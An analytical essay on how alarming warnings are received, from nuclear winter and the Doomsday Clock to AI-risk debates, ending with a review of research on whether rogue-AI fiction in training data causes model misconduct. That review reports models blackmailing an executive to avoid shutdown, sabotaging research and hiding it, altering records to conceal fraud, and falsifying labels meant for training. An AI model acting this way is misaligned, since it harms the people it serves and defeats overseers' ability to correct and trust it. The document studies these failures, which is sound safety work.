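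The organisers of the Washington conference tried to keep science apart from policy. When the campaigner Ralph Nader asked whether a successful first strike would be suicidal for the attacker, Sagan replied that this was a policy question, but added that if "Nation A" made an effective first strike on "Nation B", Nation A would probably have committed suicide even if nobody fired back.

Powell found that neither the theory nor the film seems to have made nuclear war feel more imminent. In surveys, Americans' fear of one had peaked in 1982 and was already falling. The publicity may still have had an effect, since fear might have fallen faster without it.

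### What the critics attacked

The meteorologist Kerry Emanuel wrote in *Nature* that research on nuclear winter had become "notorious for its lack of scientific integrity" (Emanuel 1986, *Nuclear winter*). He objected that researchers had not quantified the large uncertainties about the fires and their smoke, that their climate models were very approximate, and that results had appeared in the popular press before peer review. But he welcomed the study his article introduced, on how smoke plumes behave in their first hours, as a step towards turning political advocacy into science.

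Martin, who studied the dispute as a case of politics in science, found that several technical choices had favoured alarming results. One TTAPS scenario involved only 100 megatons, but it required 1,000 bombs and a vast number of burning cities, each of just the right size. Many readers concluded from it that any 100-megaton war would cause a nuclear winter. The group's model also treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, so it could not show how the oceans would warm the land. The paper mentioned this in its text, but its summary and tables highlighted the extreme cold inland.

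In the summary and conclusion of a companion paper, the ecologist Paul Ehrlich and 19 others raised the possibility of human extinction without explaining how everyone would die. Martin offered the counterexample of Tasmania, a southern island with plenty of hydroelectric power and enough sheep to help a modest population through a failed harvest.

Much of the disagreement was about what the scientists had to prove. TTAPS and Ehrlich wanted to show that the worst outcomes were possible, so that leaders would consider them. Their critics wanted an estimate of the most likely outcome, and expected strong evidence before anyone changed policy. Both aims are reasonable, because a government needs a likely figure for planning and a worst case for deciding which risks it will not take. Problems arose when readers mistook a worst case for a forecast.

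The bitterest attack came from Russell Seitz, a researcher attached to Harvard's Center for International Affairs. In 1986 he argued in *The National Interest*, and then in *The Wall Street Journal*, that the theory of nuclear winter was political advocacy presented as science. He quoted famous physicists as speaking of it with contempt, and Martin wrote to them to check the quotations. Freeman Dyson denied having called the TTAPS study "an absolutely atrocious piece of science", Richard Feynman could not remember whether his quotation was accurate, and Jonathan Katz confirmed that he had called nuclear winter "humbug". Victor Weisskopf thought he might have said that the science was unreliable, rather than terrible.

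The TTAPS group was no more careful in its reply. It defended the science and the peer review but also attacked Seitz's credentials. One member called him a stock investment consultant who dabbled in atmospheric physics and had never been the main author of a peer-reviewed paper. Martin found several errors in this description.

Later models at first softened the forecast. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, who had both worked on the subject from early on, suggested that "nuclear autumn" would be a better name, though they did not think this overturned the basic theory. Scouras, Ice and Proper (2024), in *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?*, report that many studies after TTAPS found milder effects, but that most still found serious ones worldwide. In the early 1990s, improved models again showed average land temperatures falling by 10°C to 20°C. (Scientists now agree fairly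 well on what a given amount of high-altitude smoke would do, but not on how much a war would produce.)

Not all the reviews were hostile. *Scientists on nuclear winter*, a letter in The Christian Science Monitor, answers a column that had called the theory more propaganda than science. It cites an international report that reviewers had examined at a workshop in 1985. Scientists from the American nuclear weapons laboratories took part, and the report's account of the atmosphere largely agreed with that of the National Academy of Sciences.

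These critics objected to the timing, the emphasis on worst cases and the politics, and generally did not complain that nuclear winter sounded like a film. The controversy is therefore better evidence that showmanship can damage trust than that people reject warnings for resembling fiction.

### Whether the publicity did lasting harm

The publicity probably brought the theory more official attention in the short run than a quiet publication would have. Congress held hearings in 1984 and 1985, ordered the defence secretary to report on the subject, then asked for the report again. It also required the government to seek joint studies with the Soviet Union.

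In the mid-1970s scientists warned that nuclear war could destroy much of the ozone layer, and the National Academy of Sciences studied the question. The ozone scientists ran no publicity campaign, unlike those who warned of nuclear winter in 1983, and the press took little notice. The danger became famous only in the early 1980s, through Jonathan Schell's book *The Fate of the Earth*. By then, smaller warheads had removed much of the basis for it. The peace movement was also weak in the 1970s and strong in 1983, so the nuclear winter campaign cannot explain all of the difference in attention.

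The publicity also made it easy for opponents to attack Sagan instead of the evidence. He contributed little to the TTAPS calculations, according to Smithsonian magazine, but many people thought of the theory as his. The columnist William F. Buckley Jr. mocked his arrogance. Supporters of President Reagan's planned missile shield had a particular reason to object to the theory, because a shield that let through even a modest number of warheads might not prevent a nuclear winter. Some of them founded the George C. Marshall Institute in 1984 and pressed news organisations to balance criticism of the shield with favourable views. The institute later used the same tactics against climate science.

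Scouras and colleagues attribute the American government's loss of interest in nuclear winter mainly to the end of the Cold War, scientific uncertainty and the lack of a practical remedy. Sagan wanted the world's arsenals cut to between 500 and 2,000 warheads, which most officials thought dangerous or impossible. Mixing science with politics gave some officials "a ready excuse" to ignore the findings.

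The end of the Cold War probably does not fully explain the decline in publications. In the literature that Scouras and colleagues reviewed, publications peaked soon after 1983 and had fallen to one or two a year by 1987, two years before the Berlin Wall came down. The attacks of 1986 may have contributed, but the decline had begun before them. The first rush of studies may also have answered the easier questions.

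Officials could also accept the science without accepting Sagan's conclusions. The Pentagon told Congress in 1985 that the possibility of climatic effects only strengthened the case for preventing nuclear war, by which it meant deterrence. Reagan cited nuclear winter in support of his missile shield. The theory might therefore have had little effect on policy even if nobody had questioned its credibility.

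Defenders of the nuclear winter theory think it changed a great deal. Robock and colleagues write that the prospect of nuclear winter helped motivate Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev to end the arms race, and Gorbachev mentioned Sagan's influence at a 1988 summit with Reagan. But Scouras and colleagues found no definitive evidence that the theory led to arms cuts. Gorbachev's compliment is weak evidence of why he acted, especially since the Soviet government had used the theory for propaganda from the start.

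People still cite the episode as a cautionary tale. *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016) calls it a "scientific fiasco" and groups it with the failed predictions of Ehrlich's 1968 bestseller, *The Population Bomb*. But Sagan had allowed for error. WNYC's *How the Threat of Nuclear Winter Changed the Cold War* quotes him as saying in October 1983, "Maybe we've all made some serious mistake in the calculations", and adding that he wouldn't want to bet his life on it.

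### The Doomsday Clock

The Doomsday Clock is an older and more openly theatrical warning. It has appeared since 1947 in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine founded in 1945 by Manhattan Project scientists. Midnight stands for catastrophe, and the countdown imitates the one before a nuclear explosion. The magazine's Science and Security Board sets the time each year after consulting a second board that includes eight Nobel laureates.

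On 27 January 2026 the board moved the Clock from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026) lists expiring nuclear treaties, climate change, AI and disinformation among the reasons. IET's *Doomsday Clock ticks closer to midnight amid rising global risks* (2026) adds biotechnology, conflict between states and the rise of nationalist autocracies.

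The Clock has serious weaknesses as a measurement. Its seconds do not correspond to a probability, a date or a number of deaths, so nobody can work out what a move of four seconds means or check later whether it was right. A single reading also does not show which danger has changed. If the nuclear risk fell while the risk from AI rose, the hands might not move.

Readings from different decades are not comparable either. The Clock stood at four minutes to midnight in November 1983, when the superpowers had tens of thousands of nuclear weapons and Soviet leaders feared an attack. In 2026 it stands at 85 seconds, which supposedly puts the world much closer to disaster, although there are now only about 12,000 nuclear weapons. The board could answer that it now counts more dangers, since it added climate change only in 2007, but that would mean the scale has changed too. The Clock also moves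 too rarely to register a sudden crisis. It stayed at seven minutes throughout the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

Critics such as the psychologist Steven Pinker regard the Doomsday Clock as a publicity device rather than an objective indicator of danger. Its defenders can largely agree, because the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists presents it as a symbol and publishes its reasons alongside. Those reasons are often sober. The Bulletin's *Disruptive technologies* (2026) opens its discussion of AI with investment, scientific uses and the tendency of language models to make things up. But far more people see the time on the Clock than read the reasons, and a warning that has stood within about two minutes of midnight since 2018 may lose its power to alarm. The Clock's setting does not show whether people have also come to trust the scientists less.

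### Accepting or rejecting *The Terminator*

AI researchers face dismissal more directly, because many listeners think of *The Terminator* before a researcher has said anything. The journalist Kelsey Piper said on a podcast in 2021 that science fiction had "sort of damaged" work on AI risk. She argued that people who imagine armed robots and a lone time traveller will naturally find the whole idea ridiculous. Eliezer Yudkowsky complained in 2018 that journalists put a picture of the Terminator on every article about the subject. He also wanted the films left out of the discussion because he thinks people treat them as evidence.

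In 2016 Eden tried to separate what he called "pulp" singularities, the robot uprisings of popular films, from hypotheses that scientists could examine. He found that a serious account of the singularity has three parts: accelerating progress, intelligence far beyond the human level, and a sharp break with the past. Critics can therefore dispute specific claims. The physicist Eric Chaisson, for example, accepts the first two but sees no reason to think the change would matter more than earlier steps in evolution.

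Eden's report contains some evidence that resemblance to fiction does harm. Critics often attacked the plots of films as if researchers had proposed them, and some attributed those plots to writers who had explicitly rejected them. An American think tank called Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking "fear-mongering luddites". But these examples also count against the remedy that Eden, Piper and Yudkowsky all propose. The confusion continued even though the writers had distanced themselves from the films and newspapers had run many articles correcting the misconceptions.

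The blogger skluug thinks that denying AI risk resembles *The Terminator* makes matters worse. Researchers who fear that AI could become more powerful than people and not share human goals are worried about roughly what happens in the film, so skluug thinks honesty requires them to admit it, even if it is embarrassing. Skluug also thinks denial sounds evasive. If a speaker says the danger is nothing like the film and then describes machines that kill everyone, listeners will wonder whether they have misunderstood or the speaker is hiding something. If asked whether the risk is like *The Terminator*, skluug would answer "yes", set aside the time travel, and explain the rest with some humour.

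skluug is right that it is inaccurate to flatly deny that AI risk resembles *The Terminator*, since Skynet's motive and its escape from human control both have counterparts in the technical arguments. But a flat "yes" would also mislead, because it suggests one sudden awakening and a robot war, and leaves out gradual loss of control and the misuse of obedient machines. An accurate answer would say that the resemblance is partial and specify which parts match, which takes only a sentence or two more.

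It is harder to say which answer would persuade more people, because neither Skluug nor Piper offers any data. Skluug believes audiences find the film silly largely because a machine exterminates humanity in it. If so, they would find the real warning silly too. Piper's description suggests they are laughing at the time traveller and the guns, in which case separating the danger from the film should help.

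The available experiments give little support to Piper's worry that film images make warnings about AI look ridiculous. If they did, people who saw such images beside a warning should have become less wary of AI. In Bingaman and colleagues' experiment, these people supported AI least, and in Young and Carpenter's, the phrase "killer robots" made no significant difference. However, both experiments measured views of the technology, not of the person giving the warning, and people can become more wary of AI while thinking less of a scientist who mentions science fiction.

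Researchers could test this by having one speaker give three randomly chosen audiences talks that differ only in whether the speaker accepts, rejects or ignores the comparison with science fiction. They would then ask listeners how worried they were and how much they trusted the speaker. The experiment would be worth repeating with officials and scientists, whose ridicule may matter more to a researcher's career than the public's.

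### Experiments on trust in the messenger

Most of the relevant experiments concern climate change. John Kotcher and colleagues (2017) showed 1,235 Americans a social media post by an invented climate scientist. Depending on the version, he reported a finding, described the risks, discussed possible solutions, called for action in general, or urged one of two specific policies. Describing the risks or calling for action in general did not measurably reduce his credibility, which fell only when he called for more nuclear power stations.

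This suggests that a scientist risks more by backing an unwelcome remedy than by warning of a danger. It may help explain Sagan's difficulties, since he coupled his findings with a call for deep cuts in nuclear weapons. But the invented scientist wrote one calm post, whereas Sagan campaigned for months against organised opposition.

How scientists present uncertainty also affects how much people trust them. Lauren Howe and colleagues (2019) gave a national sample of Americans predictions about rising seas. People trusted the scientists more when the prediction came with both a best and a worst case than when it came with neither. Adding only the worst case did not increase trust. Giving both cases also stopped helping when people were also told that unpredictable storm surges made the full effects impossible to quantify.

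Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner (2020) ran five experiments with more than 6,000 Americans during the Covid-19 pandemic. They found that playing down a forecast's uncertainty could increase support for policies based on it, but if scientists later reversed the forecast, the benefit shrank and trust could fall. Scientists also revised their forecasts of nuclear winter, from a confident announcement in 1983 to a milder estimate in 1986. The experiments concerned a pandemic already under way, so their results may not apply to warnings about an engineered disease that nobody has yet seen.

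An alarming message can also fail to persuade people without damaging the credibility of its source. In a study by Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer (2011), people who strongly believed that the world is just became more sceptical about global warming after reading an article with a dire ending, but not after reading one with a more hopeful ending. The samples were small, with 97 students in the main experiment. The much larger experiment by Vlasceanu and colleagues found that alarming facts made people more willing to share information about the climate.

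The evidence for AI and nuclear war is much less direct. Hoes and Gilardi asked people how dangerous AI was after they read about catastrophe, but their answers do not show whether they trusted whoever issued the warning. The studies of *The Day After* that Fiske reviewed covered trust in the government's handling of war and peace, which is weak evidence about trust in scientists. The climate results are a reasonable starting point for both subjects, but Americans had strong political views about climate scientists long before these experiments and may judge an unfamiliar AI researcher quite differently.

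### How the dismissal has fared

By 2026, resemblance to fiction no longer kept loss of control off official agendas. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by Bengio and colleagues with advice from a panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, treats loss of control as one risk among several. The UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI and Anthropic published investigations of their own incidents, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project called for the industry to pause or slow down.

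Some of these statements are stronger evidence than others, since a government institute that reports its own failure has less to gain than a company with products to sell. Official concern does not prove that a catastrophe is likely, since governments also plan for dangers that never occur.

Many critics, including Farrell, Shalizi and Jerry Kaplan, remain unpersuaded. Kapoor and Narayanan have partly changed their position. Their remaining disagreement with Cotra is about how well AI agents could hide and how quickly they will improve. Evidence can help settle both questions.

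The fact that the warning eventually got through does not show that the films did no harm. Officials might have acted years earlier if it had not sounded like a film, or years later if films had not made the idea familiar. Attitudes changed as AI systems became more capable and after researchers had records of the systems' conduct to examine. Sceptics could dispute the logs of the Hugging Face attack, which they could not do with a forecast that appeared in a Sunday magazine before its calculations were published.

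## Whether stories about rogue AI make AI systems behave worse

Stories about rogue AI may influence AI systems as well as the public. Companies train these systems on huge amounts of internet text, which includes plot summaries of *The Terminator*, arguments about HAL, news reports about dangerous AI and papers by safety researchers. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI systems learn from such text to expect AI to misbehave, and then misbehave themselves. They call this self-fulfilling misalignment, a term they take from a 2025 essay by the researcher Alex Turner.

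### How a model could learn the part

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous collection of text. It can then continue almost any document but does not yet behave like an assistant. In post-training, developers train it on sample conversations and reward the answers people prefer.

Knowing what kind of person is writing makes it easier to predict what they will write next. According to *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026), a speaker's values and style tend to stay the same throughout a document, so a model may learn to infer them. On this view, pretraining teaches the model to imitate many kinds of speaker, and post-training assembles the assistant from parts of them. If many of the AI characters in the pretraining text lie and resist shutdown, the assistant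 may pick up some of their habits.

Anthropic found an early hint that stories about AI can affect how AI systems behave. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) estimated which training passages did most to make a particular answer more likely. In one case, an assistant refused to consent to being shut down, saying that it enjoyed living and learning. For a model with 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the most influential passage came from Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2010: Odyssey Two*. In that passage, the computer HAL seems lonely and is sorry that the crew cannot stay.

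The next two passages described a man close to death in a desert and a day with chronic illness, and neither was about AI. A model could therefore learn to object to being shut down from human stories about survival, even if nobody had written about HAL. Grosse and colleagues also searched only part of the training text, did not trace the effects of post-training, and found that influence was usually spread over many passages. HAL's place at the top of the list is suggestive but does not show that the novel changed the model's behaviour.

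### Four diets of text

A better test is to train similar models on different text and compare them. Tice and colleagues did this with models of 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. They trained a third on the ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents in which AI systems behaved badly, and a fourth on a similar mix in which the invented AI systems behaved well.

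They then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. In one scenario, based on a passage in *AI 2027*, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The invented documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The other 1,503 were held out, with no matching documents, to test whether the models applied what they had learned to new situations.

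The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. It includes two more models that received the bad examples only near the end of pretraining. The last two columns show results after post-training, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Training text | Matched questions | Held-out questions | Matched, after post-training | Held-out, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
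| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% | 34% | 31% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% | 23% |
| Bad examples throughout | 51% | 40% | 21% | 15% |
| Bad examples in the last 9% | 67% | 60% | 42% | 38% |
| Bad examples in the final 1% | 74% | 68% | 43% | 38% |
| Good examples throughout | 9% | 6% | 9% | 7% |

The fall from 45% to 31% is evidence that ordinary writing about AI makes a model somewhat more likely to choose the misaligned action. Adding examples of bad conduct throughout pretraining raised the rate to 51%, but made no difference on the held-out questions. After post-training, this model chose the misaligned action less often than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with a clear idea of bad conduct may be easier to train out of it.

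Bad examples that came late in training raised misalignment on the held-out questions too, and part of the increase remained after post-training, so the reassuring result does not extend to them. The timing of the text, which developers control, therefore seems to matter a great deal.

A model that chose at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so the rates of 45% and 51% may partly reflect small models that did not know what to do. The much higher rates after late bad examples are harder to explain this way. Tice and colleagues also had the resources for only one training run per mix, and choosing between two written options is much simpler than working as an agent with access to email and files.

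### Fiction, news or safety research

The experiment tested writing about AI in general, not science fiction in particular. The filter removed documents that mentioned HAL 9000 or Skynet, but also those that mentioned OpenAI, safety organisations or large language models. Technical terms such as "machine learning" were among its most common triggers, and it caught a news report about a public discussion of military AI ethics. The invented documents included research papers, news articles and lectures as well as science fiction and film plots.

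Tice and colleagues tested fiction separately, but only stories with well-behaved AI characters. They used 5,219 stories based on out-of-copyright books, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. These stories were much less effective than the documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations, probably in part because much of a story's text describes scenery and other characters. The documents also resembled the test questions much more closely.

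If frightening fiction is similarly diluted, *The Terminator* may do less harm than a dry article that explains why an AI would deceive its developers. Nobody has tested this directly, but researchers could remove only fiction from one training mix, only news from another and only safety research from a third, then compare the resulting models with one trained on unfiltered data. Tice and colleagues put the cost of each of their models at about $35,000. Training on all four mixes three times would therefore cost roughly $420,000, which is a lot for a university but little for a leading AI company.

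### The blackmail tests

The best-known evidence comes from Anthropic's tests of its own models. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) describes a scenario in which Claude Opus 4 monitors email at an invented company and discovers that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Says 'Evil' Portrayals of AI Were Responsible For Claude's Blackmail Attempts*, some earlier models resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of tests.

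Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered whether Anthropic's training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, either in the part meant to make Claude safe or in the part meant to make it capable. They also considered whether the safety training had left a gap, so that the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, and they concluded that this gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of ordinary chat, but in the blackmail test the model was acting on its own with an email account. Further reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, also made the experimental models behave better, which would be surprising if such training had caused the problem.

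They think that Claude treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and did what it expected an AI character to do. In a related test where it could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The incentives were the same under any name, which supports the idea that the model was playing a character. But the result does not show where the model learned to play that character, and the misconduct was still common when the AI was called Claude.

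Anthropic then tried several kinds of extra training. The first four rows of the table show average misconduct across tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. The last row covers only blackmail, so its figures are not comparable with the others.

| Extra training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of an AI turning down similar temptations | 22% | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its values | 22% | 3% |
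| A larger set of examples with explanations | 22% | About 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a person with an ethical dilemma | 22% | About 1% |
| Documents about Claude's constitution, with positive stories about AI | 65% | 19% |

Claude's constitution is Anthropic's statement of the values it wants the model to have. Kutasov and colleagues added about 12,000 stories to their other documents, and misconduct fell by a factor of between 1.3 and 3, depending on the test. The stories were obviously fictional and did not mention blackmail. Many showed an AI calmly handling an ordinary but difficult conversation, and described its thoughts as it did so. The researchers do not know which features of the stories mattered.

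The fall from 65% to 19% shows that what a model reads can change its behaviour in situations the text does not describe. It does not show that bad stories caused the blackmail, because good stories could reduce blackmail that had another cause. The advice conversations are stronger evidence for both points, since they almost eliminated the misconduct without containing any stories about AI. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) also reports a substantial reduction from documents that discuss a model's intended rules.

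### What the headlines left out

In May 2026 several news organisations reported that Anthropic blamed science fiction for its AI models' bad behaviour, under headlines such as Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026). But the company's post on X, quoted in Leistner's *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts* (2026), blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". That description would also cover news reports and safety research.

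The headlines had some basis, because Kutasov and colleagues wrote that the model "most likely" learned its expectations of AI from science fiction. But they inferred this and did not compare fiction with other sources. The headlines also left out the gap in safety training, which was Anthropic's responsibility, since the company chose both the text the model learned from and the training that followed.

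Other explanations are possible. Kutasov and colleagues quote a model's reasoning that it has a goal of serving American interests and that decommissioning would prevent it from doing so. This is the argument from instrumental convergence almost word for word. The written reasoning doesn't show whether the model worked the argument out from its situation or repeated what it had read about AI.

*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) suggests that the conflict comes from training. Developers reward a model both for doing what users want and for being suspicious of them, which resembles HAL's conflicting orders. On this account, HAL's story is a useful comparison rather than a cause. This is plausible, but it does not easily explain why the AI's name should matter.

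### Later tests on larger models

In March 2026, two months before those headlines, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* had already reported reasons for doubt. The experiment used the documents from Tice and colleagues to train models similar to o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. OpenAI trained one model on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI, another on 230,000 about misbehaving AI, and a third on neither set. All three then had extensive training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, but no safety training.

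On questions like those in the original experiment, the models ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller. In more realistic conversations, the good and bad documents usually had similar effects, and both models behaved at least as well as the one trained on neither. The blackmail test was a partial exception because the good documents worked better. When the models worked as agents, OpenAI found no significant difference between the three on average.

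The second model did no worse than the third, which is evidence against the idea that reading about bad AI simply teaches models to be bad. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents made the model think more about alignment, whatever the AI in them did. The documents may also have made it better at recognising when it was being tested. The company calls its results preliminary, and a different or larger set of documents might have had more effect.

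Training on positive documents may also be a fragile remedy. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading ships. They trained a model on documents about clerks who follow a fair-minded charter even when it costs more, then on 8,192 sample decisions in which the charter and profit led to the same choice. When the two conflicted in later decisions, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. But when 164 of the sample decisions favoured profit over the charter, the figure fell to 13%. In conversation, the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

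The invented world is simple, and Baines and colleagues ran most versions only once. But they found that a few contrary examples also weakened a preference for profit. This suggests lessons from bad documents may be as easy to override as lessons from good ones, at least when post-training supplies clear examples.

Minder and colleagues found more benefit in starting early. They attached short first-person comments to about a tenth of their pretraining documents, including all those that a classifier had marked as harmful. In each comment, an imagined assistant judged the document by a written set of values. Models that saw these comments from the start made the risky choice in unfamiliar dilemmas 19 percentage points less often than models that saw them only at the end. Tice and colleagues found that good examples near the end worked nearly as well as good examples throughout. The two groups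 used different material and fairly small models, so it is too early to say which result will hold for the largest models.

### Misconduct that remained in 2026

Anthropic reports that its models since Claude Haiku 4.5 have not resorted to blackmail in these tests. Other kinds of misconduct remain. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, put models from six companies into simulated workplaces and searched for serious failures:

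- **Sabotage.** Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment on another AI model and interfered with it in 19 of 20 runs. In 11 of them it hid what it had done.
- **Fraud.** A company founder wanted to conceal a payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 altered the company's records to help him in all 20 runs, and Claude Opus 4.8 in one.
- **False labels.** Claude Mythos Preview had to record whether another AI had obeyed its instructions. It gave the wrong answer 86% of the time when it read that the right one would help train future models not to refuse. When the consequences were reversed, it was wrong 17% of the time.

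The researchers also found models coaching people to disclose confidential information. They adapted their scenarios to particular models until something went wrong, so the figures show that these failures happen but are not a reliable way to rank the companies.

Little of this behavior resembles the runaway-machine story. An assistant that helps its employer hide a payment is too obedient, and the models that sabotaged the experiment or falsified labels seem to have acted on moral objections. Fiction includes many sympathetic machines that defy bad orders, so replacing villains with heroes in the training text might not produce an AI that accepts human control. This is speculation, because nobody has traced any of these failures to stories.

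Better stories would not solve every problem either. The agents' cheating in the Hugging Face attack, for example, suggests a problem with what their training rewarded. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training encouraged it to.

### What writers and researchers might do

Tice and colleagues spread about 5.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of bad examples throughout training, equivalent to roughly 40,000 novels. This raised misalignment by six points on the matched questions and not at all on the others. On this evidence, one more novel about a murderous computer would make almost no difference, and a novelist has little reason to feel guilty about writing it. A famous film has more influence than its script alone because people also write reviews, jokes and summaries about it.

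The late bad examples, about 500 million tokens or the length of 4,000 novels, had a much larger effect because they came at the end of pretraining. Developers, unlike writers, decide what a model is trained on and when, so they are in a much better position to prevent the harm.

Developers also have little need to remove the stories. When Tice and colleagues added good examples to unfiltered text, the model chose the misaligned action in 9% of the matched questions. Removing most other discussion of AI as well lowered this to 4%, but after post-training the difference was only two percentage points. Filtering also removes useful text, including warnings from which a model could learn what to avoid. Many of the most effective documents described an AI that considered a harmful action and decided against it.

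Safety researchers who publish scenarios have more reason to be careful, because their work can be much more specific than a film. Tice and colleagues warn that detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning might help the model infer when someone is watching. Publishing a test can also spoil it, because later models may be trained on descriptions of it. To avoid this, Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on models pretrained before Anthropic published its report on blackmail.

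A scenario such as *AI 2027* can publicly explain how people might lose control of AI without reproducing the exact wording of a test or the details of a monitoring system. Researchers could share those details privately, or ask developers to leave them out of training data. Keeping the whole scenario private would deprive officials and voters of a warning, and models could still learn about rogue AI from decades of films and novels.
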